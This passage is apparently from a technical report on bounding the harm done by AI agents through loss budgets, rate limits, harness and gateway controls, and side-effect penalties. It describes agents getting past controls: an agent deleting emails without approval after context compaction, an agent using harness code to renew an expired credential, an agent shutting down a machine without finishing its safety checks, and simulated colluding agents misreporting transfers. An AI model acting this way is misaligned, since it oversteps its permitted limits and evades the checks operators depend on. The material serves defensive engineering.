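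Using models from several companies may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. What remained was still correlated between models. The correlation was higher for more capable models, and it made no significant difference whether the same company had built both. The paper uses a standard formula to show why this matters:

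variance of the average action = (1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² ÷ *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

Here *N* is the number of agents, *σ*² is the variance of one agent's unexplained behavior, and *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. In this experiment the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). With 50 independent agents, 2% of the variance would remain.

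Agents that act alike do not always cause harm. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that model traders brought prices closer to true value when their information was accurate. When every trader received the same false commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The faulty inventory in the running example is also shared false information.

Evidence on whether agents copy each other is mixed. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, they generally followed the crowd far more than people do and corrected themselves less. By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on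 their own information.

Agents also have trouble making different choices when doing so is rewarded. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) cites an experiment in which two copies of a model made the same choice 27% of the time when the game rewarded different choices, compared with 4% for people. In the paper's own small pilot, 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and the less crowded side won. Once six of the 11 were copies of the stronger model, those copies did worse than the agents running the weaker model. Giving each agent a private random number to help it break ties did not restore the stronger model's advantage. An operator should therefore plan for all of its agents acting at once.

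### Reserve, act, then confirm or refund

In Mohammadi's design, a program outside the agents' control keeps the accounts. Each agent has one, and so do each workflow (a group of agents working on one job) and the organization. An action goes through five steps:

1. Price: the program sets the charge from its own records of what the action is, and never from what the agent calls it.
2. Check: it looks at the agent's account, the workflow's and the organization's, and refuses the action if the charge would take any of them over its limit.
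3. Reserve: it deducts the charge from all three accounts.
4. Act: the agent carries out the action.
5. Confirm or refund: the program makes the charge permanent if the action went ahead, or returns it if the agent canceled the action or the company successfully reversed it.

Suppose an agent wants to place a $20,000 order, for which the charge is $10,400. The limits and balances below are invented.

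| Account | Limit | Reserved or confirmed so far | With the new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $25,000 | $5,000 | $15,400 |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $60,000 | $70,400 |
| Organization | $250,000 | $242,000 | $252,400 |

The program refuses the order because of the third account, although the agent and its workflow both have plenty left.

Checking the budget and reserving money from it must be a single operation. If the organization has $12,000 left and two agents each check for $10,400 before either deducts it, both buy, and spending goes $8,800 over the limit. When Khan tested several agents sharing a spending budget, they overspent in all 30 runs without a lock to make each agent wait its turn, and never overspent with one.

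An agent must also reserve part of the budget before it acts. Otherwise the accounts would leave out orders still in progress, which could be most of the orders during a burst of buying. Some of Knight Capital's position limits left out such orders.

Refunding an agent's share of a budget is risky when nobody knows whether the agent's action took place. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a budget for two payments, one for each of two agents. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling program treats the agent as failed and refunds its share. The second agent spends the refund, and then the first agent's payment goes through, which makes three payments on a budget for two.

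Waiting longer before the refund does not solve this, because the sender cannot tell a request that never arrived from a reply that is late. Zhu and Wang keep the charge in place until the receiving system either confirms the action or proves that it did not happen and no longer can. If neither is possible, the program never refunds the charge. Mohammadi suggests canceling old reservations when the budget runs low, but by this argument that is safe only if the agent has not yet sent its request.

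A lost connection causes a similar problem, because two data centers that lose contact might each spend the last $10,000 of the same budget. Zhu and Wang prove that an agent cut off from the rest can safely keep spending only from a share set aside for it in advance. Setting shares aside brings back some of the waste of an equal split. In Mohammadi's test, a reservation took 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test used a single machine that kept its accounts in memory, without the durable records and coordination that a real company would need.

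### What the simulation found

Mohammadi simulated the purchasing agents over 1,000 time steps and repeated each arrangement 300 times. The price alert raises each agent's chance of proposing an order from 0.05% to 5% per step for 50 steps. The 50 agents therefore propose an average of 125 orders during those 50 steps and about 24 during the other 950. The table compares the resulting losses with the $250,000 the company accepts.

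| Arrangement | Average loss ÷ accepted loss |
|---|---|
| Separate caps, 50 agents | 2.4 |
| Separate caps, 200 agents | 9.7 |
| Separate caps, 1,000 agents | 48 |
| Circuit breaker, losses visible at once | 1.03 |
| Circuit breaker, losses visible after 50 steps | 2.2 |
| Shared budget, 10 to 1,000 agents | about 0.48 |

The 50 agents went over the accepted loss in all 300 runs with separate caps and in none with the shared budget. The true rate with the shared budget is therefore below 1.3%, with 95% confidence. Separate caps were safe for a group of ten agents.

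The figure of 48 is less surprising given that Mohammadi kept the accepted loss at $250,000 throughout, even though 20 times as many agents lose 20 times as much. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably accept a larger loss, so the comparison between the shared budget and separate caps at 50 agents is more informative.

The 0.48 arises because the program is set to deduct 52% of each order's price from the budget, while the company loses only 25% on average. A fully used budget therefore corresponds to a loss of 25 ÷ 52, or 48%, of the limit. With a delay of 50 steps, the burst ends before the circuit breaker trips.

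Mohammadi also tested an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the $50,000 cap. Separate caps let all of it through, and losses reached 3.9 times the accepted amount. The shared budget let through $459,000 however small the pieces were, because the charges for the pieces add up to the charge for the whole transfer. That is still a large theft, and it used nearly the whole budget. Limiting each agent to 5% of the budget reduced the theft to $200,000. The overall limit also held when 40 agents worked together.

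The shared budget also blocks useful work. It let through every routine order before the burst but only 14% of the orders during it. Ordinary orders, which had nothing to do with the alert, then had to wait until the budget was refilled. A budget half as large still let through 93% of routine orders. Separate accounts for workflows help here too. When one workflow misbehaved, capping it at 60% of the budget let another workflow complete 89% of its work instead of 48%.

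Refilling the budget at short intervals limits bursts, but a spender can wait and spend again after each refill. In a test with three periods, a campaign that timed its orders this way got 72% of them through.

### Where a shared budget fails

The accounts limit total charges, so the company's losses stay within the limit only if the charges are right. As described earlier, charges at half the correct level led to excessive losses in 32% of runs, and two other failures were worse.

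In the first, colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge. They moved $1.0 million, and losses exceeded the accepted amount in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's defense has the program identify each action from the tool and request the agent actually uses. The company then depends on whoever maintains the list of action types, because an error in that list would have the same effect as the agents' lie.

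The second failure can happen without any dishonesty. The price alert that makes all the agents buy may also make their orders harder to cancel or resell. Mohammadi simulated this by lowering the average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. Each order then lost 75% of its price on average, but the program still charged 52%. Losses exceeded the accepted amount in 59% of runs, with no sign of a problem in the accounts.

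Raising the charges when the burst begins helps only if the program detects the burst almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still went over, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting it. Delay matters because the agents propose 2.5 orders a step, at a charge of about $7,800 each, which uses up even a full budget in about 13 steps. Mohammadi calls the pricing of such linked losses the central open problem.

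### A loss budget for the volume deletions

Suppose the company in the running example sets a loss budget of $25,000 for deleting volumes. The number of deletions this allows depends on which of the three measures the company uses to charge each deletion to the budget.

| Measure | Charge per deletion | Deletions allowed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $100 | 250 | $25,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $2,000 | 12 | $1,200 |
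| 95th percentile | $0 | any number | $100,000 by the first complaint |

At the mean charge, the agent uses up the budget in five minutes and stops 15 minutes before the first complaint. This is the main advantage over the circuit breaker and the error budget, which both relied on confirmed errors and allowed a loss of $110,000. The average loss here is $25,000, but if the volumes in use are scattered at random, the loss exceeds this about 38% of the time.

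Adding up separate expected shortfall charges errs in the other direction. Calculating expected shortfall once for the whole batch would allow about 90 deletions.

The mean and the expected shortfall both depend on the assumptions that 2% of the list is wrong and that the errors are scattered through it. If 20% of the list is wrong, the 250 deletions cost $250,000 on average. If all 40 volumes in use are at the top of the list, 250 deletions cost $200,000 and even 12 cost $60,000. A company that wants a guarantee has to charge the full $5,000 for each deletion, which allows only five deletions.

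At $100 per deletion, the whole job would cost $200,000, so the agent can't finish it on this budget. The company could refund the charge for each deletion that draws no complaint within 30 minutes. The job would then proceed like a staged release in batches of 250. A batch that size almost always includes a wrong deletion, so complaints would normally stop the job after the first batch. But the refunds assume that a deletion was harmless if nobody complains within 30 minutes, which is wrong for the volume that the company reads once a year.

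The budget must also cover every agent working from the same inventory. Eight agents with separate budgets of $25,000 could together delete the entire list and lose the full $200,000. If they share one budget, they can delete only 250 volumes in total.

### Passing a budget to sub-agents

Agents often delegate parts of a task to other agents, which may delegate them again. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget that is passed down this chain. It limits six things: chain length, cumulative blast radius, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations of actions across different domains, and computing cost. A program outside the model tracks these limits, and no agent can raise them.

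For blast radius, the company gives every resource a score between 0 and 1. An agent's maximal blast radius is then the set of resources that it has permission to use and can still afford:

score of the resource ≤ the agent's ceiling − the amount already used

Muruaga proves that this set never grows as a task moves down the chain, a result called monotonicity. It holds because a sub-agent receives no permissions that its parent lacks, has no higher ceiling, and starts with its parent's usage already counted against it.

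By default, each sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's. Suppose the first agent starts with a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.1. It has 0.9 left, enough for a live database, which Muruaga scores at 0.88. Its sub-agent has 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 left, enough for a shared team document (0.40) but not for a customer's personal record (0.72). The next agent down has 0.49 − 0.1 = 0.39 left, enough only for a calendar entry (0.14).

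The proof requires the scores to be the same for every agent in the chain, but it doesn't require them to be accurate. Muruaga calculates them from the number of people or systems affected (40%), irreversibility (40%) and the sensitivity of the data (20%). On this scale, losing a live database counts about as much as changing six calendar entries. A scale from 0 to 1 can't easily represent losses that differ by a factor of thousands. Muruaga notes correctly that the values affect only how tight the theorem's bound is, but a company needs the bound to reflect actual harm.

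The tests of this part are also limited. Muruaga's software gave the expected answer in all 99 constructed scenarios, which had chains of two to eight steps. This shows that the program follows its rules. The paper's most striking results, on preventing data theft, come mainly from a different check that forbids certain combinations of actions.

The theorem compares each agent with its parent but does not limit the combined total for sub-agents of the same parent. If the parent is allowed 1.0, ten sub-agents with ceilings of 0.7 each satisfy the theorem but could together use 7.0. Narrower permissions don't solve this, because two agents can hold the same narrow permission and both spend the last dollar, as Zhu and Wang point out.

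*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) adds the missing rule for computing resources:

an agent's own use + the budgets of all its sub-agents ≤ the agent's budget

If every agent obeys this rule, the whole tree of agents stays within the first agent's budget. An agent with $25,000 could keep $5,000 and give four sub-agents $5,000 each. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the same rule and reports no violations when agents delegated work in its tests. But the rule governs only how agents divide a budget, so the lost payment reply described above can still cause overspending.

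Dividing a budget also leaves some of it unused. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), an earlier proposal for military agents, gives eight surveillance drones an irreversibility budget of 5 points each but caps the group at 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so a busy drone can use its full 5 while others use less, and the group limit still applies. Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission but does not test it. The drones pause only after reaching the limit, so the last action can exceed it, as with spending caps that software checks after each call.

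### Who sets the budget and who approves exceptions

Sahoo divides responsibility among four parties. Developers build the accounting, the agency buying the system checks that agents cannot bypass it, regulators set standards for scoring actions, and the mission commander sets the size of the budget and decides when to refill it.

Financial firms already have to make similar decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to set risk limits based on their capital, strategy, experience and risk tolerance. Where appropriate, the limits apply to individual traders, trading desks and the whole firm, much like Mohammadi's three levels of accounts. Firms must count orders toward these limits as soon as they send them. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the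 EU* (2026) that trading, risk and compliance staff should set the limits together. A company with purchasing agents could likewise involve its finance department, since the purchasing team benefits from a generous budget.

A company might set the budget higher than the loss it accepts, because in Mohammadi's simulation, a budget equal to that loss went more than half unused on average. But the risk of excessive losses began to rise when the budget was about 1.5 times the accepted loss, and when it was twice the accepted loss, losses exceeded the accepted level in 33% of runs.

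Any fixed budget will sometimes block an action that the company wants. Under the EU regulation, a firm may submit a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk staff must check the order and a designated person must authorize it. ESMA adds that traders may not override a hard block on their own.

Mohammadi's design handles exceptions similarly. The approver charges each approved action to a separate account that others can audit, rather than raising the budget, and may approve only a certain number in each period. In the simulation, allowing up to 50 exceptions let 93% of the work after the burst go ahead and put another $75,000 at risk. Mohammadi does not count approved losses when reporting how often a budget fails, but the company still bears them.

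A limit on the number of exceptions, like any count, does not limit their total value. Fifty approvals could cover fifty orders of $50,000 each, which add up to the original $2.5 million. The exception account therefore needs its own dollar limit, and the company should include that amount when it decides how much it can afford to lose.

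## Where a limit is enforced and what the agent is told

An operator can put an impact limit in the agent's instructions, in the program that runs the agent, or in the system the agent acts on. In the running example, "delete at most 5 volumes a minute" could be a sentence in the prompt, a counter in the software that passes on the agent's commands, or a rule in the storage provider's API. An agent can exceed some of these limits much more easily than others.

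### In the agent's instructions

An instruction is the easiest limit to set, but an agent can lose it during a long job. When a session grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval before deleting them. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

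The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, compared with 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. This agent ran on one open model, gpt-oss-120b, but summaries also lost most such instructions across the paper's main tests, keeping an average of 17%. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back to each summary raised this to over 90%.

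Developers often leave a limit in the prompt when ordinary code could check it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found 268 such constraints in 27 agent systems, including limits on the length of a list. Code can check a cap on deletions just as easily.

### In the program that runs the agent

Developers call this program the harness. It gives the model its tools and carries out the tool calls, so it can count them and refuse any that exceed a limit. Compacting the model's context does not affect the count.

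Existing controls at this level are often permissions. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes the rules for Azure SRE Agent, an agent that investigates and repairs problems in cloud services. An administrator can allow a command, block it, or require the agent to ask for approval first, based on the tool's name and the text of the command. The rules contain no counts or rates. A rule that requires approval works only in review mode, because in autonomous mode the software approves the request automatically.

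A harness that counts tool calls can also miss what happens inside them, as with the script in the mirror accident. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore proposes enforcing rules in the operating system, which can observe every program that a tool call starts. Fixed rules are not enough, because many instructions that developers write for agents depend on context, such as whether the agent has run the tests before saving a change.

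Another weakness is that the agent may be able to access the harness. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes Microsoft's first year with Azure SRE Agent. At first, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine. When the agent's GitHub credential expired in an early test, the agent used the harness's source code to work out how to get a new one, and asked a researcher to complete the login.

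Microsoft has since moved model-written code into a separate virtual machine that holds no real credentials. Tools inside it receive a placeholder, which a program outside exchanges for a credential that works once, for one approved operation. The token in the PocketOS incident had no such restrictions.

### In the system the agent acts on

A limit in the system itself applies to an effect however the agent produced it. Since Railway extended its 48-hour deletion window to the programming interface, "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can no longer destroy a volume in one step, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026). The interface applies the same rule to every agent and person without needing to identify the sender, and none of them can edit the rule.

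| Where the limit is | What it counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Whatever the agent keeps track of | The agent loses, miscounts or ignores it |
| Harness | Tool calls | One call deletes many volumes, or each agent has its own counter |
| Storage system | Deleted volumes, whoever sent the command | Someone sets the limit too high |

Operators prefer to enforce limits in the system itself because the limits then hold even if the model behaves badly. The Kubernetes design by Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It puts the most important rules, such as a ban on reducing a program to zero copies, in the API server, the central program that handles every change to the cluster. These rules apply even if the agent steals a credential and contacts the API server directly. A gateway between the agent and its tools repeats some of the rules.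 It can refuse a request earlier and has more information about it, including which user is behind it.

The same design sets budgets for the number of changes that each agent and session may make in a period of time. A circuit breaker stops the agent and passes the incident to a person in any of these cases:

- Repeated repairs of the same object have failed.
- The gateway has repeatedly refused the agent's requests.
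- A change has not improved the measurement that raised the alarm.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a program when the problem is in a database the program depends on. The gateway's rate limit slows the loop until a budget for changes to each object ends it. The paper suggests no values for these budgets.

The budgets are in the gateway because the API server's rules apply to each request separately, with no count of earlier ones. They can block a request to reduce a program to zero copies, but not the tenth restart in an hour. The budget for changes therefore holds only if the agent cannot reach the cluster without going through the gateway, so the design cuts off the agent's network access to the API server.

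A gateway also helps a company that does not own the system. The company in the running example cannot change its provider's interface, and a provider's own limit may be far too high, like the AWS limit described earlier. But the company can send every deletion through a gateway it controls and give the provider's credential only to that gateway.

The disadvantage is that the system usually has the least information about why the agent is acting. A storage provider cannot distinguish an abandoned disk from a customer database unless someone has labeled them. The limit also applies to engineers, who may need to exceed it in an emergency.

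### Google's levels and control plane

Google applies these ideas in its site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping its services running. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe five levels of autonomy for agents that deal with incidents:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing | Investigate, approve and carry out changes |
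| L1, assisted | Investigate and suggest causes | Approve and carry out changes |
| L2, partial autonomy | Carry out changes after approval | Approve each plan |
| L3, high autonomy | Carry out changes without approval in specific, well-defined situations | Handle new problems and those that need several steps |
| L4, full autonomy | Handle whole incidents, including reversing repairs that fail | No required step |

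An agent starts at a low level and moves up to L3 or L4 for a particular kind of incident only after a statistically significant record of success. Google measures success by comparing the agent's answers with repairs that human experts have verified. An answer must match the verified repair exactly, down to the version of the program that needs replacing. Unlike the error-budget rule described earlier, this rule does not give a new agent the most freedom. Google does not publish the success rate it requires.

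Google assesses the risk of each action when an agent proposes it, so even an agent that has reached L3 is not guaranteed permission to act alone. The assessment takes into account current incidents, releases in progress, the service's remaining error budget and the time of day. For example, redirecting traffic away from a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous at the region's busiest hour.

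The agent that proposes repairs, AI Operator, cannot carry them out directly. It sends each one to a control plane called Actus, a separate system that manages all changes by agents:

1. Plan: Actus offers the agent a list of available tools and turns its choice into an exact plan.
2. Check: Actus does a mandatory dry run, confirms that the action addresses an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it.
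3. Authorize: if the risk score is high or the system is behaving abnormally, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
4. Follow up: after the action, Actus checks whether it succeeded.

Before servers are taken out of service, Google's control plane also checks that enough capacity remains, and it enforces a rate limit across all callers. These checks are the same for agents and people, and they would apply to a mistake like the one behind the 2017 S3 outage. In a companion article in *AI in SRE*, Malesevic and Heiser likewise hold agents to the same safety requirements as people and existing software.

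Agents also have their own rate limits and circuit breakers because they can get stuck in a loop. In an emergency, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from all agents at once.

AI Operator has worked on thousands of incidents, acting alone on minor ones and with approval for critical operations. But the improvements Google has measured come from tools that only give engineers information. Suggesting a likely cause reduced the average time to bring an incident under control by 10% in a controlled comparison, and automatically generated dashboards reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues show that a large operator considers such a control plane worth building, but they do not report how often Actus stopped a harmful action or how often an approved one caused damage, so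 their account does not measure how much harm it prevents.

### Microsoft's year with Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft reported in 2026 that it was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and that they had handled over 35,000 incidents. The company was unusually open about failures in its account of the first year.

In one case, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines after completing five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent recalled a similar situation in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut down one of the machines. It had permission to do this, and a limit on the number of shutdowns would also have allowed a single shutdown. A program outside the agent could have prevented the mistake by requiring all five results before it carried out the shutdown.

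Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. In the running example, the agent could list the 2,000 volumes but not delete any of them. Microsoft considers this rule safe but too crude, because restarting a disposable test machine requires the same approval as shutting down a critical one. Microsoft also found that the agent could sometimes produce a blocked effect in another way.

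Microsoft is therefore building a separate program that scores each action on three things:

- the operation, such as restarting a machine or shutting it down
- the target, such as a test machine or one that customers depend on
- the evidence, such as whether the safety checks are recent and complete

Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, and a person would review the rest. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no measurements of it.

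Each of the 2,000 volume deletions is the same operation on a volume marked unused, so the scoring program could find the 40 wrong marks only with evidence from outside the inventory. Even accurate scores for single actions would not limit the total loss, because 2,000 deletions that each carry a low risk can cost $200,000. The company would still need a rate limit or a loss budget.

### How well agents predict what they will use

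If a limit works without the agent's cooperation, an operator can choose whether to tell the agent about it. An agent that knows its limit might do the most important work first, keep enough in reserve to undo a mistake, or ask for a larger allowance before starting. But to plan this way, the agent needs a rough idea of how much of its allowance the rest of the job will use.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, questions that require searching, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse. The first three tasks used the model's own computation, while the warehouse used money, time and storage space. The researchers recorded each run without a budget, then replayed it up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible.

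In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimated ranges that missed the true figure were more often too low than too high. For successful runs, the ranges contained the true figure at most 50% of the time, and less than a third of the time in most combinations. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether they would succeed.

Models also recognized failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An operator can therefore act on an agent's warning, but should not assume a run is on track because the agent hasn't given one.

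For the warehouse, the researchers compared the models with a simple formula:

predicted further use = (use so far ÷ turns so far) × total turns − use so far

If an agent has spent $40,000 in 4 of 12 turns, the formula predicts another $80,000. The models usually predicted storage space better than the formula did, but the formula was often about as good as the models at predicting spending. A harness can calculate the formula's prediction without calling the model.

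Training helped, but unevenly. After training, a small model's ranges contained the true figure 47% of the time on the puzzles and 78.5% for warehouse costs. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another.

### Whether telling the agent helps

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that web-search agents were more accurate when shown how many tool calls they had used and how many remained. On one difficult benchmark, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, and two other models also improved. With only 10 calls per tool, the informed agent scored 12.8%, about the same as an uninformed agent with 100. The experiment did not include a control group given an unrelated message, so the extra text itself may have made a difference.

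Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, added that control in a study of 5,835 runs. An agent had to repair a short faulty program. It submitted a complete version each turn and learned only how many hidden tests the program had passed. The main comparison used 136 programs, each run four times under every condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and the software blocked any call predicted to exceed it.

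Some agents received a sentence stating the budget. Others received a placebo sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Condition | Programs repaired | Tokens per repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Cap enforced, no added sentence | 53.5% | 1,179 |
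| Cap enforced, placebo sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Cap enforced, budget stated | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points and the tokens per repaired program by a factor of about 12. Compared with saying nothing, the success rate was 4.4 points higher when the agent was told the budget and 7.2 points higher with the placebo, so the information about the budget did not explain the gain. The success rate was 2.8 points lower with the stated budget than with the placebo, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7).

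With a tighter cap that allowed about one attempt, stating the budget lowered the success rate by 4.2 points compared with the placebo, though the interval only just excluded zero. A countdown after every turn did no better (58.0% success) than an unrelated message (58.7%).

These results come mainly from one open model working on short programs, and the main comparison used only one placebo sentence. A smaller model repaired nothing under any cap, so its results could not show whether the information helped. Longer jobs give an agent more room to plan, and a stronger model might make better use of a stated budget.

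### What this implies for budgets of harm

*BAGEN* and the placebo experiment both concern resources, such as tokens, money and time. Harm is probably harder to predict. An agent underestimates how many tokens it will need even though it generates them itself, while the loss from an action often depends on facts the agent does not have. In the running example, an agent that relies on the inventory would predict no loss. This is a reason to calculate charges outside the agent, as Mohammadi's loss budget does.

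The placebo experiment also suggests that an enforced limit can work even if the agent does not know about it, though it is an open question whether this holds for limits on actions. Nabi and colleagues point out that agents cannot track their token use reliably but can count their actions, so a stated limit on actions may be more useful than one on tokens. An agent can easily follow "You may delete 20 more volumes", but a loss budget in dollars is harder to plan with if the agent does not know what each action will cost.

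Resource budgets also differ from budgets of harm in purpose. An operator usually wants an agent to use the resources it has, and Liu and colleagues told the agent to "Make the best use of the available resources." With a loss budget, the best result is to finish the job without using any of the budget. An agent that treats a $25,000 loss budget as an allowance might delete volumes it is unsure about because the losses would fit within the budget. Neither experiment tested for this, so an operator who discloses a loss budget should at least avoid wording that encourages the agent to spend it.

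An agent needs to know why the system refused an action. *ActPlane* criticizes operating-system controls for refusing actions without explanation. An agent that receives only an error message may keep retrying, or change a part of its plan that did not cause the refusal. A more useful refusal would name the limit and give the next step, such as waiting 12 seconds before another deletion or asking a particular person for approval.

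## Side-effect penalties in alignment research

The limits described so far restrain an agent from outside. Alignment researchers have mostly tried instead to change the agent's goal. Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A side-effect penalty lowers this reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world beyond its task.

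The penalty covers side effects that most reward functions omit. A designer who wants a robot to carry a box across a room rewards it for arriving with the box. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot loses no reward by knocking it over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but could not list everything else in the room that should stay as it is. Similarly, an agent that earns a point for each storage volume it deletes gets the point whatever the volume held.

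*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides a reward into two parts, one for the task and one for the rest of the environment. Designers can usually specify the first part but rarely the second. Since people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, a general penalty for changing things is a rough substitute for the second part.

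### The general form

Most proposals fit one formula:

total reward = task reward − *λ* × deviation from the baseline

The designer has to choose three things:

- The baseline is the state of affairs against which the designer measures impact. It might be the world as the agent found it, or the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing.
- The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number.
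- The weight, *λ* (lambda), sets how much task reward one unit of deviation costs.

Unlike a ban, a penalty allows damage that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase in a robot's path with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but the robot can walk around the vase, whereas it has to break the eggs to make the omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty is larger than the gain from taking a shortcut through the vase and smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

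### Comparing the world with and without the agent

An early proposal dealt with very powerful future systems. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worried that such a system might pursue even a harmless goal destructively, for example by shutting down the internet to filter spam. They gave it this objective:

*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the task score, *R* is the penalty and *μ* is its weight. The task score has an upper bound that the system can nearly reach without much difficulty. The penalty has no upper bound, so even the best task score cannot offset an enormous impact.

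The baseline is the world in which the attempt to switch the system on failed. In the paper's setup, the "on" signal travels along a wire with a tiny chance of failing, which makes this world a real possibility. The penalty compares the forecast if the signal arrives (*X*) with the forecast if it does not (¬*X*).

The penalty compares forecasts rather than single outcomes because every action changes the world somehow. Suppose the system makes breakfast for a fickle voter, whose vote then decides a close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so making the breakfast hardly changes the forecast and the system receives almost no penalty.

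To compare the forecasts, the designer describes the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* stands for one combination of values for all these facts, one possible penalty is:

*R* = the largest difference, over all *V*, between *P*(*V* | *X*) and *P*(*V* | ¬*X*)

The system could not take over the world without changing some of the facts. But with billions of facts, any exact combination is extremely unlikely in both forecasts, so the largest difference between them could be tiny even after a major change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula might also work.

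A system with no impact at all would be useless, so the paper looks for ways to allow a chosen effect. In one example, two systems aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each calculates one coordinate, and its objective counts only the case in which the other system is switched off. The laser would miss with only one coordinate, so each system predicts that it will have no impact, but together they hit the asteroid. The paper, which contains no experiments, also warns that several low-impact systems could have a large combined impact, as the purchasing agents did when each had its own cap.

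### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure that a program can calculate, at least in a small world. It starts from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *γ*^*N*

*N* is the smallest number of steps from state *x* to state *y*, and *γ* (gamma) is a number just below 1, so distant states score lower. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. If the designer sets *γ* to 1, every reachable state scores 1.

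The simplest penalty is unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. It equals 1 after any irreversible change, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent that cannot avoid breaking one vase therefore has no reason to spare the other 99.

Relative reachability instead counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

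deviation = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(current, *s*), 0)

The maximum with 0 means that the agent pays for losing options but not for gaining them.

### A small world worked by hand

Researchers usually test such penalties in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. This one has six:

| Start | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and breaks the vase if it enters that square. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move. The short route through the vase's square takes two moves and scores 8, while the detour along the bottom row takes four and scores 6, so without a side-effect penalty the agent breaks the vase.

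The agent can stand on any of the other five squares while the vase is intact and on any of the six squares once it is broken, which gives 11 states. From the start, the agent can reach all of them, assuming it can keep moving after it reaches the goal. Breaking the vase puts the five states with an intact vase out of reach, so with *γ* = 1 the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour leaves all 11 states reachable, so its deviation is 0.

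| Route | Score without penalty | Deviation | Score with *λ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 8 | 0.45 | 3.5 |
| Around the vase | 6 | 0 | 6 |

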